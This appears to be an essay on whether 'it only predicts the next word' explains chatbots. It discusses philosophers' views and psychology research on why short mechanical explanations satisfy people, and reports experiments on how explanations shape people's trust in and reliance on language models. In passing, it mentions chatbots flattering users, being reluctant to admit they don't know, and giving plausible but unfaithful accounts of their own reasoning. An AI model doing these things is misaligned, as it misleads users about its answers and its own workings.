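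In May 2026 Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and that "just" is not Bender's word. This is a fair complaint against people who treat the phrase as short for the three-line argument above. But descriptions can be inaccurate, and this one says that the system works "without any reference to meaning". The 2021 paper also gave a reason for this claim. It said, in a passage that *Deflating Deflationism* quotes, that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Whether a system has a model of the world is an empirical question, and some systems trained on prediction have limited ones.

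Bender has also made claims that go beyond description. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. Her claim is correct if it means that pretraining doesn't aim at truth, but false if it is about how often the answers are right, since Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers most of the questions in Artificial Analysis's factual test.

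Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, limited the phrase in a 2026 blog post to language models, excluding the AI systems that companies build around them. Mitchell uses "parroting" to mean learning to follow a text piece by piece, not playing back memorised passages. She writes that the phrase named the mistake people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. GPT-2's confident history of an imaginary president shows that this reasoning is wrong. But a bad argument for a model's intelligence isn't evidence that the model lacks intelligence, and Piper's example of the repaired game relies on more than fluency.

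### When to say that a system believes something

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the common reading of him as someone who thinks models are nothing but predictors. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote him as their main example of that view, and his 2022 paper does say that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. But he regrets having written that many tasks "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". He wants to know when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief" without qualification, and isn't trying to establish what a model ultimately is.

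Shanahan's answer depends on the system. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a program. He is happy to say that it encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs. A simple chatbot at least behaves in some way, and saying that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a certain paper is a convenient way to make sense of what it writes. But it can't go and see whether a pot across the room is full of water, and for Shanahan, talk of belief belongs first of all to creatures that can go and look, and then change what they say and do. The word "belief" becomes more suitable as developers add images, tools such as web search or running code, and finally a robot's body or an avatar in a virtual world.

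This is more helpful than a single verdict on all language models, and it lets the answer change as products do. When Claude read an error message on Piper's computer and corrected the code, it found something out and acted on it, though only inside a computer.

Shanahan finds it harder to say whether models reason, because logic doesn't depend on what sentences are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can see this without knowing what a squirgle is. So a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out reasoning. Shanahan's concern is whether we can trust the reasoning. A theorem prover is a program designed to derive conclusions by fixed rules of logic, while a language model may only be imitating arguments it has read. Shanahan thinks we could fully trust a model's arguments only if we found a mechanism inside it that follows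 the logic. In mathematics, though, people can also check the finished proof, regardless of how the model produced it.

In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, models' own probabilities were a fairly good guide to which of their answers were right, so the models carried some information about truth. This suggests that Shanahan went too far in the 2022 paper by writing that the mechanisms inside a bare model can't in themselves be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. Shanahan could reply that the tests used finished products, not bare models, and that carrying such information is not the same as being able to check a claim against the world.

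### The opposite mistake

Rejecting the argument from prediction doesn't establish that language models have minds like ours. Even if predicting text well takes a model of the world, a system with such a model may lack other features of a human mind. Othello-GPT, for example, has a model of the board, but the best-studied version learned from random games, so nothing in its training favoured winning, and there is no reason to think that it enjoys playing.

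*Deflating Deflationism* recommends considering each mental state separately. On some theories, a belief is just an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. The four philosophers who wrote it call such theories "metaphysically undemanding". They think that a model that meets these conditions has beliefs in this limited sense, even if human beliefs involve more. They advise much greater caution about consciousness, because many theorists think it requires much more, such as emotional sensitivity and self-awareness.

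A chatbot's statement that it is sad is very weak evidence that it is. Training text is full of people describing pain and joy, so a model learning to predict the next word would learn to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. The same reasoning fails for arithmetic, because a model can't keep giving correct answers to new sums without some way of working them out.

The same four philosophers also treat people's readiness to attribute mental states to chatbots as some evidence that chatbots have them. This is the weakest part of their case, because people became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s that the philosophers themselves mention as a case where first impressions mislead. Researchers can look for internal states that meet the undemanding conditions without relying on how people talk about chatbots.

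People who expect a model to have a mind like ours can also misjudge what it can do. Piper advises readers to expect Claude to do what "a very smart, very motivated human" would do on almost any computer task. This is probably more accurate than expecting autocomplete, but it wouldn't prepare readers for the easy questions that the best models still get wrong.

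## Why short mechanical explanations satisfy people

The argument that a chatbot can't think because it only predicts the next word has serious gaps, but many people find it convincing. This may be partly because of how people judge explanations in general. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, and that they prefer explanations that mention smaller parts or trace several effects to one cause. These studies were about zippers, lizards and diseases, not language models, so applying their findings to the next-word account is an inference.

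### Feeling sure about zippers

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants in their procedure saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as can openers and zippers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations.

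*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that people often give very thin explanations of how a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle works. They may name only one or two correct parts, and they may connect even those wrongly.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People can easily check whether they know a fact, since someone trying to recall the capital of Peru either thinks of a name or doesn't. With a device, they may notice the visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account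 of short-range radio waves. Because the question can have either meaning, people can answer the easier version, about how to use a device, and feel that they have explained its mechanism.

The illusion has been replicated. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. It's less clear what the drop in ratings measures. In one experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the devices they hadn't explained. The effect remained in two further experiments that included a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said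 they knew less about how snow forms. Failing to explain something seems to make people feel generally ignorant, as well as showing them a particular gap in their knowledge.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, supports this view, but it also found the illusion for familiar film plots, contrary to the earlier research. When the list of things to rate included common procedures, the illusion disappeared. The evidence that the illusion differs between devices and stories is therefore weaker than the evidence that it exists.

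A chatbot has no visible parts like a bicycle's chain, which should make the illusion weaker, but the next-word account may supply a substitute. Someone who has heard it can watch the words appear one after another and mistake this output for the mechanism. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes the general mistake as assuming that understanding a phenomenon at one level, such as what we can observe, means understanding the mechanisms underneath.

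Anyone can apply Rozenblit and Keil's test to the next-word account by writing down, step by step, how predicting words gets a model from "36 + 59" to "95". Most people would probably get stuck after the first step. Lindsey and colleagues needed specialised tools to work out the steps in one model.

The next-word account can create an illusion of understanding even where it is accurate. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that scientifically correct explainer videos can lead learners to overestimate their understanding. In one comparison, text explanations did no better than videos.

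People use the feeling of understanding to decide when to stop asking questions, so they can stop too early if the feeling is premature. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people want to know about algorithmic decisions, describes understanding as a process of dealing with gaps until people feel they have a "working understanding". If "it predicts the next word" produces that feeling, a person has little reason to ask what the predictions depend on.

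More detail might not help everyone. The forum post *Breaking the illusion of understanding* quotes the abstract of a consumer study that divided people into "explanation fiends" and "explanation foes". Foes felt that they understood a product less after a detailed explanation than after a coarse one, and also thought less of it. They tended to score low on a test of whether people deliberate before answering. Foes might likewise feel that they understand a language model less after a lecture on activations and attention heads than after hearing that it predicts the next word.

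People who discover that they can't explain something don't necessarily change their opinions about it. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* confirmed, in a much larger sample than earlier studies, that people rate their understanding of a political policy lower after trying to explain it. But an earlier finding that the attempt also changes their attitudes to the policy has not replicated consistently.

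### Explanations that mention smaller parts

In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg, Keil and three colleagues tested how adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation affects people's opinion of it. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

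*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises results from 81 people without training, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. The untrained people and the students found bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when it was added.

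This might be a special attraction to brains, or a general liking for reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes than the thing explained. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor compared the two possibilities in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ranked six sciences so that each could be explained by the one below it: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They then had 259 people rate explanations of phenomena from all six on a scale from −3 to 3.

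One question was why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. A bad answer was that they are looking for mates, and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive version added that aggressive behaviour goes with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones. Experts in each field confirmed that the additions explained nothing further. The versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words.

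People's preference for reductive explanations is modest and doesn't extend to every subject. On average, they rated reductive explanations 1.26 and the others 1.04. Quality had a much larger effect, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. Among the online workers who made up just over half the sample, adding reductive information raised the rating of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but that of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. When the researchers analysed each science separately, the effect of reductive information was statistically significant only for psychology and marginal for four others. In social science, people rated reductive explanations lower than the others (0.90 compared with 1.13).

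Length also affects how people rate an explanation. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) varied length and neuroscience separately. Adding neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and making explanations longer raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. Plain references to the brain worked as well as technical terms.

Pictures of brains don't seem to make explanations more convincing. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that brain images made people judge scientific reasoning more favourably, but Weisberg and colleagues list four later studies that failed to replicate this. In another experiment, irrelevant neuroscience in the text raised people's ratings of explanations, but adding a picture didn't raise them further.

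Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that adding neuroscience to an explanation had a mild effect on how laypeople rated it. The effect varies with the example. Over 15 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen were asked in class to rate explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one.

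Expertise gives some protection. In an online study of 430 people, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among the less expert. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in science or philosophy for *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019). Väth and colleagues report that these experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap than in the earlier study of six sciences. Yet in the study by Väth and colleagues, even some academics with years of experience gave two or three points to "explanations" that only repeated the finding.

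The next-word account has the form of a reductive explanation because it explains an essay or a computer program in terms of single words. For some questions, it also resembles the bad explanations in these experiments. "Because it predicted the next word" doesn't explain why a chatbot got a tax question right, since it applies equally to wrong answers. The experiments suggest that people without training would still find this answer a little more satisfying than an empty one that didn't mention words or prediction.

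In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018), 82 participants chose which methods could help scientists answer various questions. The methods ranged from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about whole societies. Participants generally preferred methods from the same field as the question or from the next more fundamental field, so people don't seem to want everything explained by its smallest possible parts.

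This suggests a psychological answer to Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's question of why people who reduce a model to something simpler stop at tokens. Words are one step down from a conversation, while matrix multiplication is several steps down and may seem too remote from an essay to explain it.

People's existing beliefs may matter too. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. As Weisberg and colleagues point out, no participants read a version without neuroscience, so the experiments can't show how much the neuroscience itself contributed. Still, someone who thinks AI is overrated may well be less critical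 of "it's just predicting words" than someone who uses a chatbot for work every day and likes it.

### One cause for many effects

People also tend to prefer explanations with fewer independent causes. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes experiments, published in 2007, in which participants were told how common certain diseases were and had to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or two unrelated ones. Most chose the single disease when the two explanations were equally likely, and most didn't choose the pair until it was ten times as likely.

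When researchers stated how probable each explanation was, however, people chose the more probable one, even if it involved two diseases. Adults also showed no preference for simplicity in a version designed for young children, which made the numbers and causes clearer. Lombrozo suggests that people rely on simplicity when they lack a better guide to what is likely. Most people lack one when they try to explain a chatbot, since they can't see inside it and may have little idea which explanations are plausible.

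*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, by Pacer and Lombrozo, reports four experiments in which people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, called root causes, whatever the total number of causes. For example, a patient who is tired and losing weight might have insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, which makes two causes, both unexplained. If depression produced both problems, there are three causes, but only depression is unexplained. The first experiment used invented diseases on an alien planet, so participants had to rely on the causal information they had read. Evidence for the more complex explanation weakened the preference but didn't remove it, and the preference was stronger when the root cause was closely linked to its effects.

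The next-word account offers a single cause closely linked to its effects, because every word a chatbot writes comes from a prediction. It seems to explain why chatbots are fluent, make up birthdays and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". But the errors probably have other causes too, such as tests that reward guessing. An account that includes all the causes is less tidy but more useful to someone who wants to prevent the errors.

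A single cause can be a good explanation. McCoy and colleagues, for example, predicted several of GPT-4's weaknesses from its training objective. People go wrong when they prefer a single cause without checking whether it explains the case they are considering.

Choosing a simple explanation can affect what people remember. In the disease experiments, people who chose an unlikely single cause tended to overestimate how often they had seen that disease. Pacer and Lombrozo found evidence that this choice contributed to the error. Someone who attributes all of a chatbot's behaviour to word prediction might similarly remember its silly mistakes better than its correct answers, but that would need testing.

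More recent research by Thalia Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggests that people prefer simple explanations partly because they overlook absent causes. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* (2025), 982 Americans across three studies compared explanations of the form "A, and not B or C" with ones of the form "B and C, and not A". They tended to ignore the "not", treating the first explanation as just "A".

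Ignoring absent causes can lead people to choose the less likely explanation. Suppose that 50% of people have disease A, 60% have B and 60% have C, all independently. A alone can cause a certain symptom, and so can B and C together. Someone who ignores absent causes compares the 50% who have A with the 36% who have both B and C, and chooses A. But only 8% have A and neither of the others (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), while 18% have B and C without A (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5). Of these two complete explanations, the pair is more than twice as likely.

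Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reduced the mistake by encouraging people to think about the absent causes. In one study, they did this by making the effects possible only if those causes were absent.

"It only predicts the next word" also combines a claim about what is present, that the system predicts words, with a claim about what is absent, that nothing else worth mentioning is going on. The first is easy to accept, but the second needs evidence from inside the model. If people treat "only" as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants treated "not", they may accept the whole sentence because the first claim is true.

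People don't always favour the explanation with the fewest parts. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor's 2018 paper cites a study by Zemla, Sloman and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with more causal factors. This can still be compatible with Pacer and Lombrozo's result, because an explanation can mention many causes and trace them all back to one.

People also rate longer explanations more highly, as the neuroscience experiments showed. So brevity probably isn't what makes the next-word account satisfying, and a longer version that kept the single cause and the small parts might satisfy people even more. Brevity may instead help the account spread. Lombrozo thinks that in everyday life people may remember simple hypotheses more easily and pass them on more often, and "it just predicts the next word" is easy to repeat.

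### Explanations of AI systems

Some researchers have tested how explanations of AI systems affect people, though most of the systems weren't chatbots. In *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge compared how well people thought they understood medical decisions made by doctors and by algorithms. People thought they understood the doctors better, partly because they overestimated how well they understood the doctors. Brief explanations of how an algorithm reached its decisions made people feel that they understood it better and made them more willing to use it.

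People can feel that they understand an AI system without being able to predict what it will do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI model's decisions. The participants felt that they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This is a more direct test than asking people to rate their understanding twice, because it compares the feeling with a practical ability.

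An explanation can raise trust without containing any information. Eiband and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using a program that recommended food. Participants received real explanations of its recommendations, empty ones, or none. Those who read empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who read real ones. The study shows that empty explanations can raise trust, but with only 30 people in three groups, it could easily have missed a difference between the effects of empty and real ones.

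*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a system's limits. The system answered questions about pictures, and the researchers weakened it by giving it some pictures without colour. Its explanations generally made it seem more competent, regardless of how well it performed, and didn't make the weakness easier to notice.

The same paper cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem convincing to users, and faithful ones, which accurately describe how the system reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one was plausible but not faithful.

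Chatbots are unusually good at producing plausible explanations. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that when people ask a chatbot for advice, its neat chains of reasons and familiar examples make the matter feel clear, so they are less likely to check. The paper argues this rather than showing it by experiment, but the claim fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

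In most of these studies, explanations made people trust or value an AI system more, but when critics say that a chatbot only predicts words, they usually want to lower people's opinion of it. People can find an explanation satisfying whether it raises or lowers their opinion of the system, so these studies are no reason to assume that the next-word account makes people more or less trusting.

### Why the other accounts satisfy too

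The same tendencies can make other explanations of chatbots appealing. "It looks up the answer" gives a single cause for all of a chatbot's answers, and anyone who has used a search engine is familiar with the process. But most people know what a search engine does far better than how it works, so they may be explaining chatbots by a mechanism they don't understand either.

"It thinks like us" also relies on a process that people only believe they understand. Cadario and colleagues found this for doctors' decisions, and it probably holds for other kinds of human thought. This account also appeals to people because both adults and children tend to like explanations that refer to goals, even where a mechanical one would be more appropriate. "It wants to be helpful" is easier to follow than a description of how training on human preferences changed the weights. It gives a single cause for a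 chatbot's politeness, flattery and reluctance to say that it doesn't know.

Of the three accounts, the next-word account most clearly explains a language model in terms of smaller parts. But more Americans chose the database account in the Searchlight survey, so that feature alone can't determine which account people prefer. They may favour whichever one they met first or can most easily connect with something they know.

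Once people accept an explanation, they can defend it against new evidence. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, uses the term "knowledge shields" for arguments that let learners keep a reductive understanding. "It's still only predicting words" can be such a shield if someone repeats it after every new ability without saying what a system that only predicts words should be unable to do. "It must have seen the answer somewhere" can protect the database theory, and a person who thinks a chatbot has a human mind can blame a bizarre mistake on carelessness.

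## Does explaining the mechanism change what people believe about the machine?

The idea that explaining a program can make it seem less intelligent is much older than large language models. In *ELIZA*, the paper that introduced one of the first chatbots, Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that AI programs can dazzle people, but that the "magic crumbles away" once someone explains their workings in plain enough language. He described the observer thinking "I could have written that" and moving the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reconsider ELIZA in the same way.

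ELIZA searches the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword has rules for taking the sentence apart and making a reply from the pieces. In "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", keeps the word between them and adds a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something said earlier. Its main script imitates a psychotherapist, because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume the therapist has a reason for asking.

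Someone who knows all of ELIZA's rules can work out why it gave a particular reply, and a programmer could use them to build a copy. Nobody can do either with a language model just by knowing that it predicts the next word, because that explanation leaves out what the model learned. So even if Weizenbaum was right about ELIZA, "it predicts the next word" might not have the same effect on people, or it might have that effect without giving them the same reason for it.

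The "AI effect" is a related habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Someone might think chess takes intelligence until a computer wins by searching through millions of moves, then decide that chess was only ever a matter of searching. Weizenbaum's observer, by contrast, changes their mind about the program rather than the task.

Either change can be reasonable. A person who learns that ELIZA has no information about boats has good reason to think it doesn't understand them. But deciding that a program isn't intelligent merely because someone can follow its steps is a version of the Redescription Fallacy.

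Weizenbaum was giving his opinion of how observers react, without reporting an experiment, and his later experience with ELIZA was different. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his recollection of how quickly people became emotionally involved with the psychotherapist script and treated it as human. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", but she began conversing with it too. But she may never have learned the rules the program followed, and people can enjoy talking to a program without believing that it has a mind. The story suggests only that knowing ELIZA was a program didn't stop people from becoming involved with it.

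### Minds for things people can't predict

Explanations might reduce belief in a machine's mind because people attribute minds to things they can't predict. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people are more likely to see human qualities in something when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they lack social contact, and when they want to understand its behaviour. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of drivers who think nothing of their car when it starts, but "give it a mind" and get angry at it when it doesn't.

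Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the part of this theory about wanting to understand. They first surveyed 49 students. Those whose computers went wrong more often were also more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). But people who know little about computers might both have more problems with them and be readier to talk about them this way, so the researchers then varied predictability themselves.

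In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, such as Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they press snooze. Others read that it does one or the other, but the owner can't choose which. On a seven-point scale, participants gave unpredictable gadgets an average of 2.02 for having a mind, intentions, emotions and similar qualities, compared with 1.69 for predictable ones. The researchers had told them to take these questions literally.

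They also repeated the gadget ratings with 23 people in a brain scanner. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when participants considered whether unpredictable gadgets had minds. This region is also active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers take this as a sign that participants may have meant their ratings literally, but they acknowledge that the region is also involved in other processes, such as responding to rewards.

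In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each typed ten yes-or-no questions to a computer they thought was running the software of a robot called Asimo. Its answers were random, but some visitors got an even split of yes and no, while others got the same answer eight times out of ten. Visitors who got an even split rated Asimo 1.87 on a five-point scale of humanlike mental qualities, compared with 1.57 for those who got mostly yes and 1.26 for those who got mostly no.

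Wanting to predict a robot can have a similar effect. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people videos of a robot doing things like clearing a table. They asked half the participants to guess what it would do next and paid them a dollar for each correct guess. This group rated the robot's humanlike mental qualities at 2.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.65 for the others. A final study suggested that seeing something as humanlike also makes it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

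All these ratings are near the bottom of their scales, so few participants can have believed that an alarm clock has a mind. But the experiments show that the same object can seem slightly more or less like a person depending on how predictable it is and how much people want to predict it.

If this theory is right, an explanation should make a machine seem less like a person only if it makes the machine easier to predict. The next-word account hardly helps with prediction. Someone who knows that a chatbot chooses each token from a probability distribution still can't tell what it will advise them about a difficult landlord. They could predict its advice better by thinking of it as an assistant that wants to be helpful, so people may keep the humanlike account because it is more useful.

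Feeling that you understand a machine may not make it seem more predictable. Museum visitors' ratings of how well they understood Asimo's "thought process" were almost unrelated to how predictable they found the robot. People were also given a simple and complete rule for what the unpredictable version of Clocky does. They attributed slightly more of a mind to such gadgets because they couldn't predict the outcome from the rule, and they can't predict a language model's output from the next-word account either.

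In these experiments, researchers changed a machine's behaviour, or people's reasons for predicting it, without explaining how the machine worked inside. To find out how an explanation affects people's beliefs, researchers have to give one to some people and not to others.

### A five-minute explanation

The most direct test with language models is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen and six colleagues. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos about language models or none. They recruited people on Prolific who had no computer science background and said they knew little about AI.

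The videos last less than five minutes each and share a narrator, an introduction and a section on learning from data. The main difference is how they present language models:

- **As machines.** The narrator explains next-word prediction. The example is "My favorite summer activity is going to the", where clues such as "summer" and "favorite" make words like "beach" or "mountains" more likely.
- **As tools.** The narrator describes what people use models for and gives tips, such as asking about the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just about Paris.
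- **As companions.** The narrator compares talking to a model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and concludes that models are "social and intelligent beings".

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers used a statistical method to sort these into three groups, which they informally called cognitive, emotional and physiological. For example, doing computations fell into the cognitive group and having intentions into the emotional group. The table compares people who saw the companion video with everyone else.

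| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but its effect remained when the researchers excluded those five from the analysis. So people who heard that a model cares about them also concluded that it has abilities the video didn't mention.

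The machine video didn't measurably lower people's ratings. Chen and colleagues don't report that group's average separately, but their other figures imply that people who saw either the machine or the tool video gave an average rating of about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for people who saw no video. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Low starting points are part of the reason the machine video didn't lower ratings of a model's mental capacities. People who already rate its physical feelings at 1.1 can't go much lower, and ratings of its emotions are not far above the minimum either. Surveys of perceived consciousness have also found mostly low ratings. But ratings of cognitive abilities were about 4.5, which left plenty of room to fall, and the researchers report no effect of the video on those either.

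Some participants may also have heard the next-word account before the study. About 86% had used ChatGPT at least a few times, and the Searchlight survey suggests that a sizeable minority of Americans recognise the account. If many who saw no video already knew that models predict words, the comparison would understate the effect of learning it for the first time. The researchers also planned the study to detect a medium-sized difference between groups, so it could have missed a small one.

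The companion and machine videos also weren't exact opposites. The companion video claims that models have empathy and understanding, but the machine video doesn't deny that they can think. It uses mental language itself, calling one stage of the process "context understanding" and explaining that a mechanism called attention helps a model to "pay attention" to clues. Someone who says "it only predicts the next word, so it can't reason" explicitly denies that models can reason, and the experiment doesn't test how that denial affects people's beliefs.

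The machine video may also have had opposing effects. Viewers learn that a model can give different responses to the same input because it chooses among several probable words. If unpredictable things seem more humanlike, as one theory holds, this could raise ratings a little while the rest of the explanation lowers them. The researchers didn't test this.

Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for people who saw no video. The increase may be reasonable, since they had just learned something, but it could also be an illusion of explanatory depth. After a few minutes of explanation, a person may feel better able to say whether a model has intentions, even though the machine video contains very little information about that.

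The machine video also made people like language models more. Viewers rated their overall feelings about them at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. They were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). The groups did not reliably differ in their confidence that they could learn simple programming of language models, given training, so the video did not clearly produce the reaction of Weizenbaum's observer, who thinks "I could have written that".

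### What people do with an answer

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants. They used the same videos and added a test of how much people rely on a language model. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice questions after reading a reply from a fictional system called Theta.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write the replies. Half were correct and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, one correct reply says people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica. It then says the government has "completely banned" diving there, and later that licensed companies offer dives.

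Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this rate varied by only about two percentage points between the four groups. So neither the machine video nor the companion video measurably changed how much people relied on Theta overall.

People who had seen the machine video were less willing to accept contradictory replies. They agreed with 57% of them, compared with about 64% in the other three groups. The 64% is inferred from the published figures, which give 62% for all four groups combined. The machine group agreed with 87% of the consistent replies, slightly more than the others. Its agreement fell by about 30 percentage points when a reply contradicted itself, compared with about 20 in the other groups.

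The researchers suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay vigilant. This is plausible, and noticing contradictions is a useful habit, but the experiment doesn't show that the video helped people find the right answer. Theta was right half the time whether or not it contradicted itself, so a contradiction was a reason to be unsure but didn't make the other answer more likely to be right. Participants were right about 45% of the time in both cases, slightly worse than guessing. The questions were outside common knowledge, and the researchers suspect many people started with wrong ideas about the answers.

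The video also did not protect viewers from wrong answers that were clear and consistent. This limitation matters more outside the laboratory, because a chatbot can make up a birthday without contradicting itself.

In the second experiment, which used ten of the original 40 mental capacities, the companion video again raised people's ratings. The average rating for the five cognitive abilities included in both experiments, such as reasoning, remembering and having intelligence, fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over the nine months between them. The average for the five emotional capacities hardly changed, from 2.14 to 2.19.

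Chen and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs may change as they become more familiar with the technology. But the fall between 2024 and 2025 could instead reflect who took part, because the researchers chose the two samples differently. In 2024 they excluded people who said they knew more than the basics about AI, and in 2025 they excluded people who used language models more than twice a week. People who rarely use a chatbot may have a lower opinion of it, perhaps because they tried one and were disappointed.

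Half the participants rated the capacities after working with Theta instead of before. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated cognitive abilities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. After the tool video, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33. The difference wasn't statistically significant across all groups combined, and the researchers hadn't specified the method for this analysis in advance. Still, seeing a system contradict itself may lower people's opinion of its intelligence more than hearing how it works. That would fit Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan's finding that people's expectations of a model depend heavily on the mistakes they see. But Theta contradicts itself in half its replies, which is probably far more often than people are used to.

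People who rated language models' cognitive abilities higher relied on Theta somewhat more, with each extra point on the seven-point scale associated with about 18% higher odds of choosing its answer. Ratings of emotional capacities made no reliable difference, and Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found much the same for belief in ChatGPT's consciousness. So an explanation that only convinced people that a chatbot has no feelings might not change how they use it.

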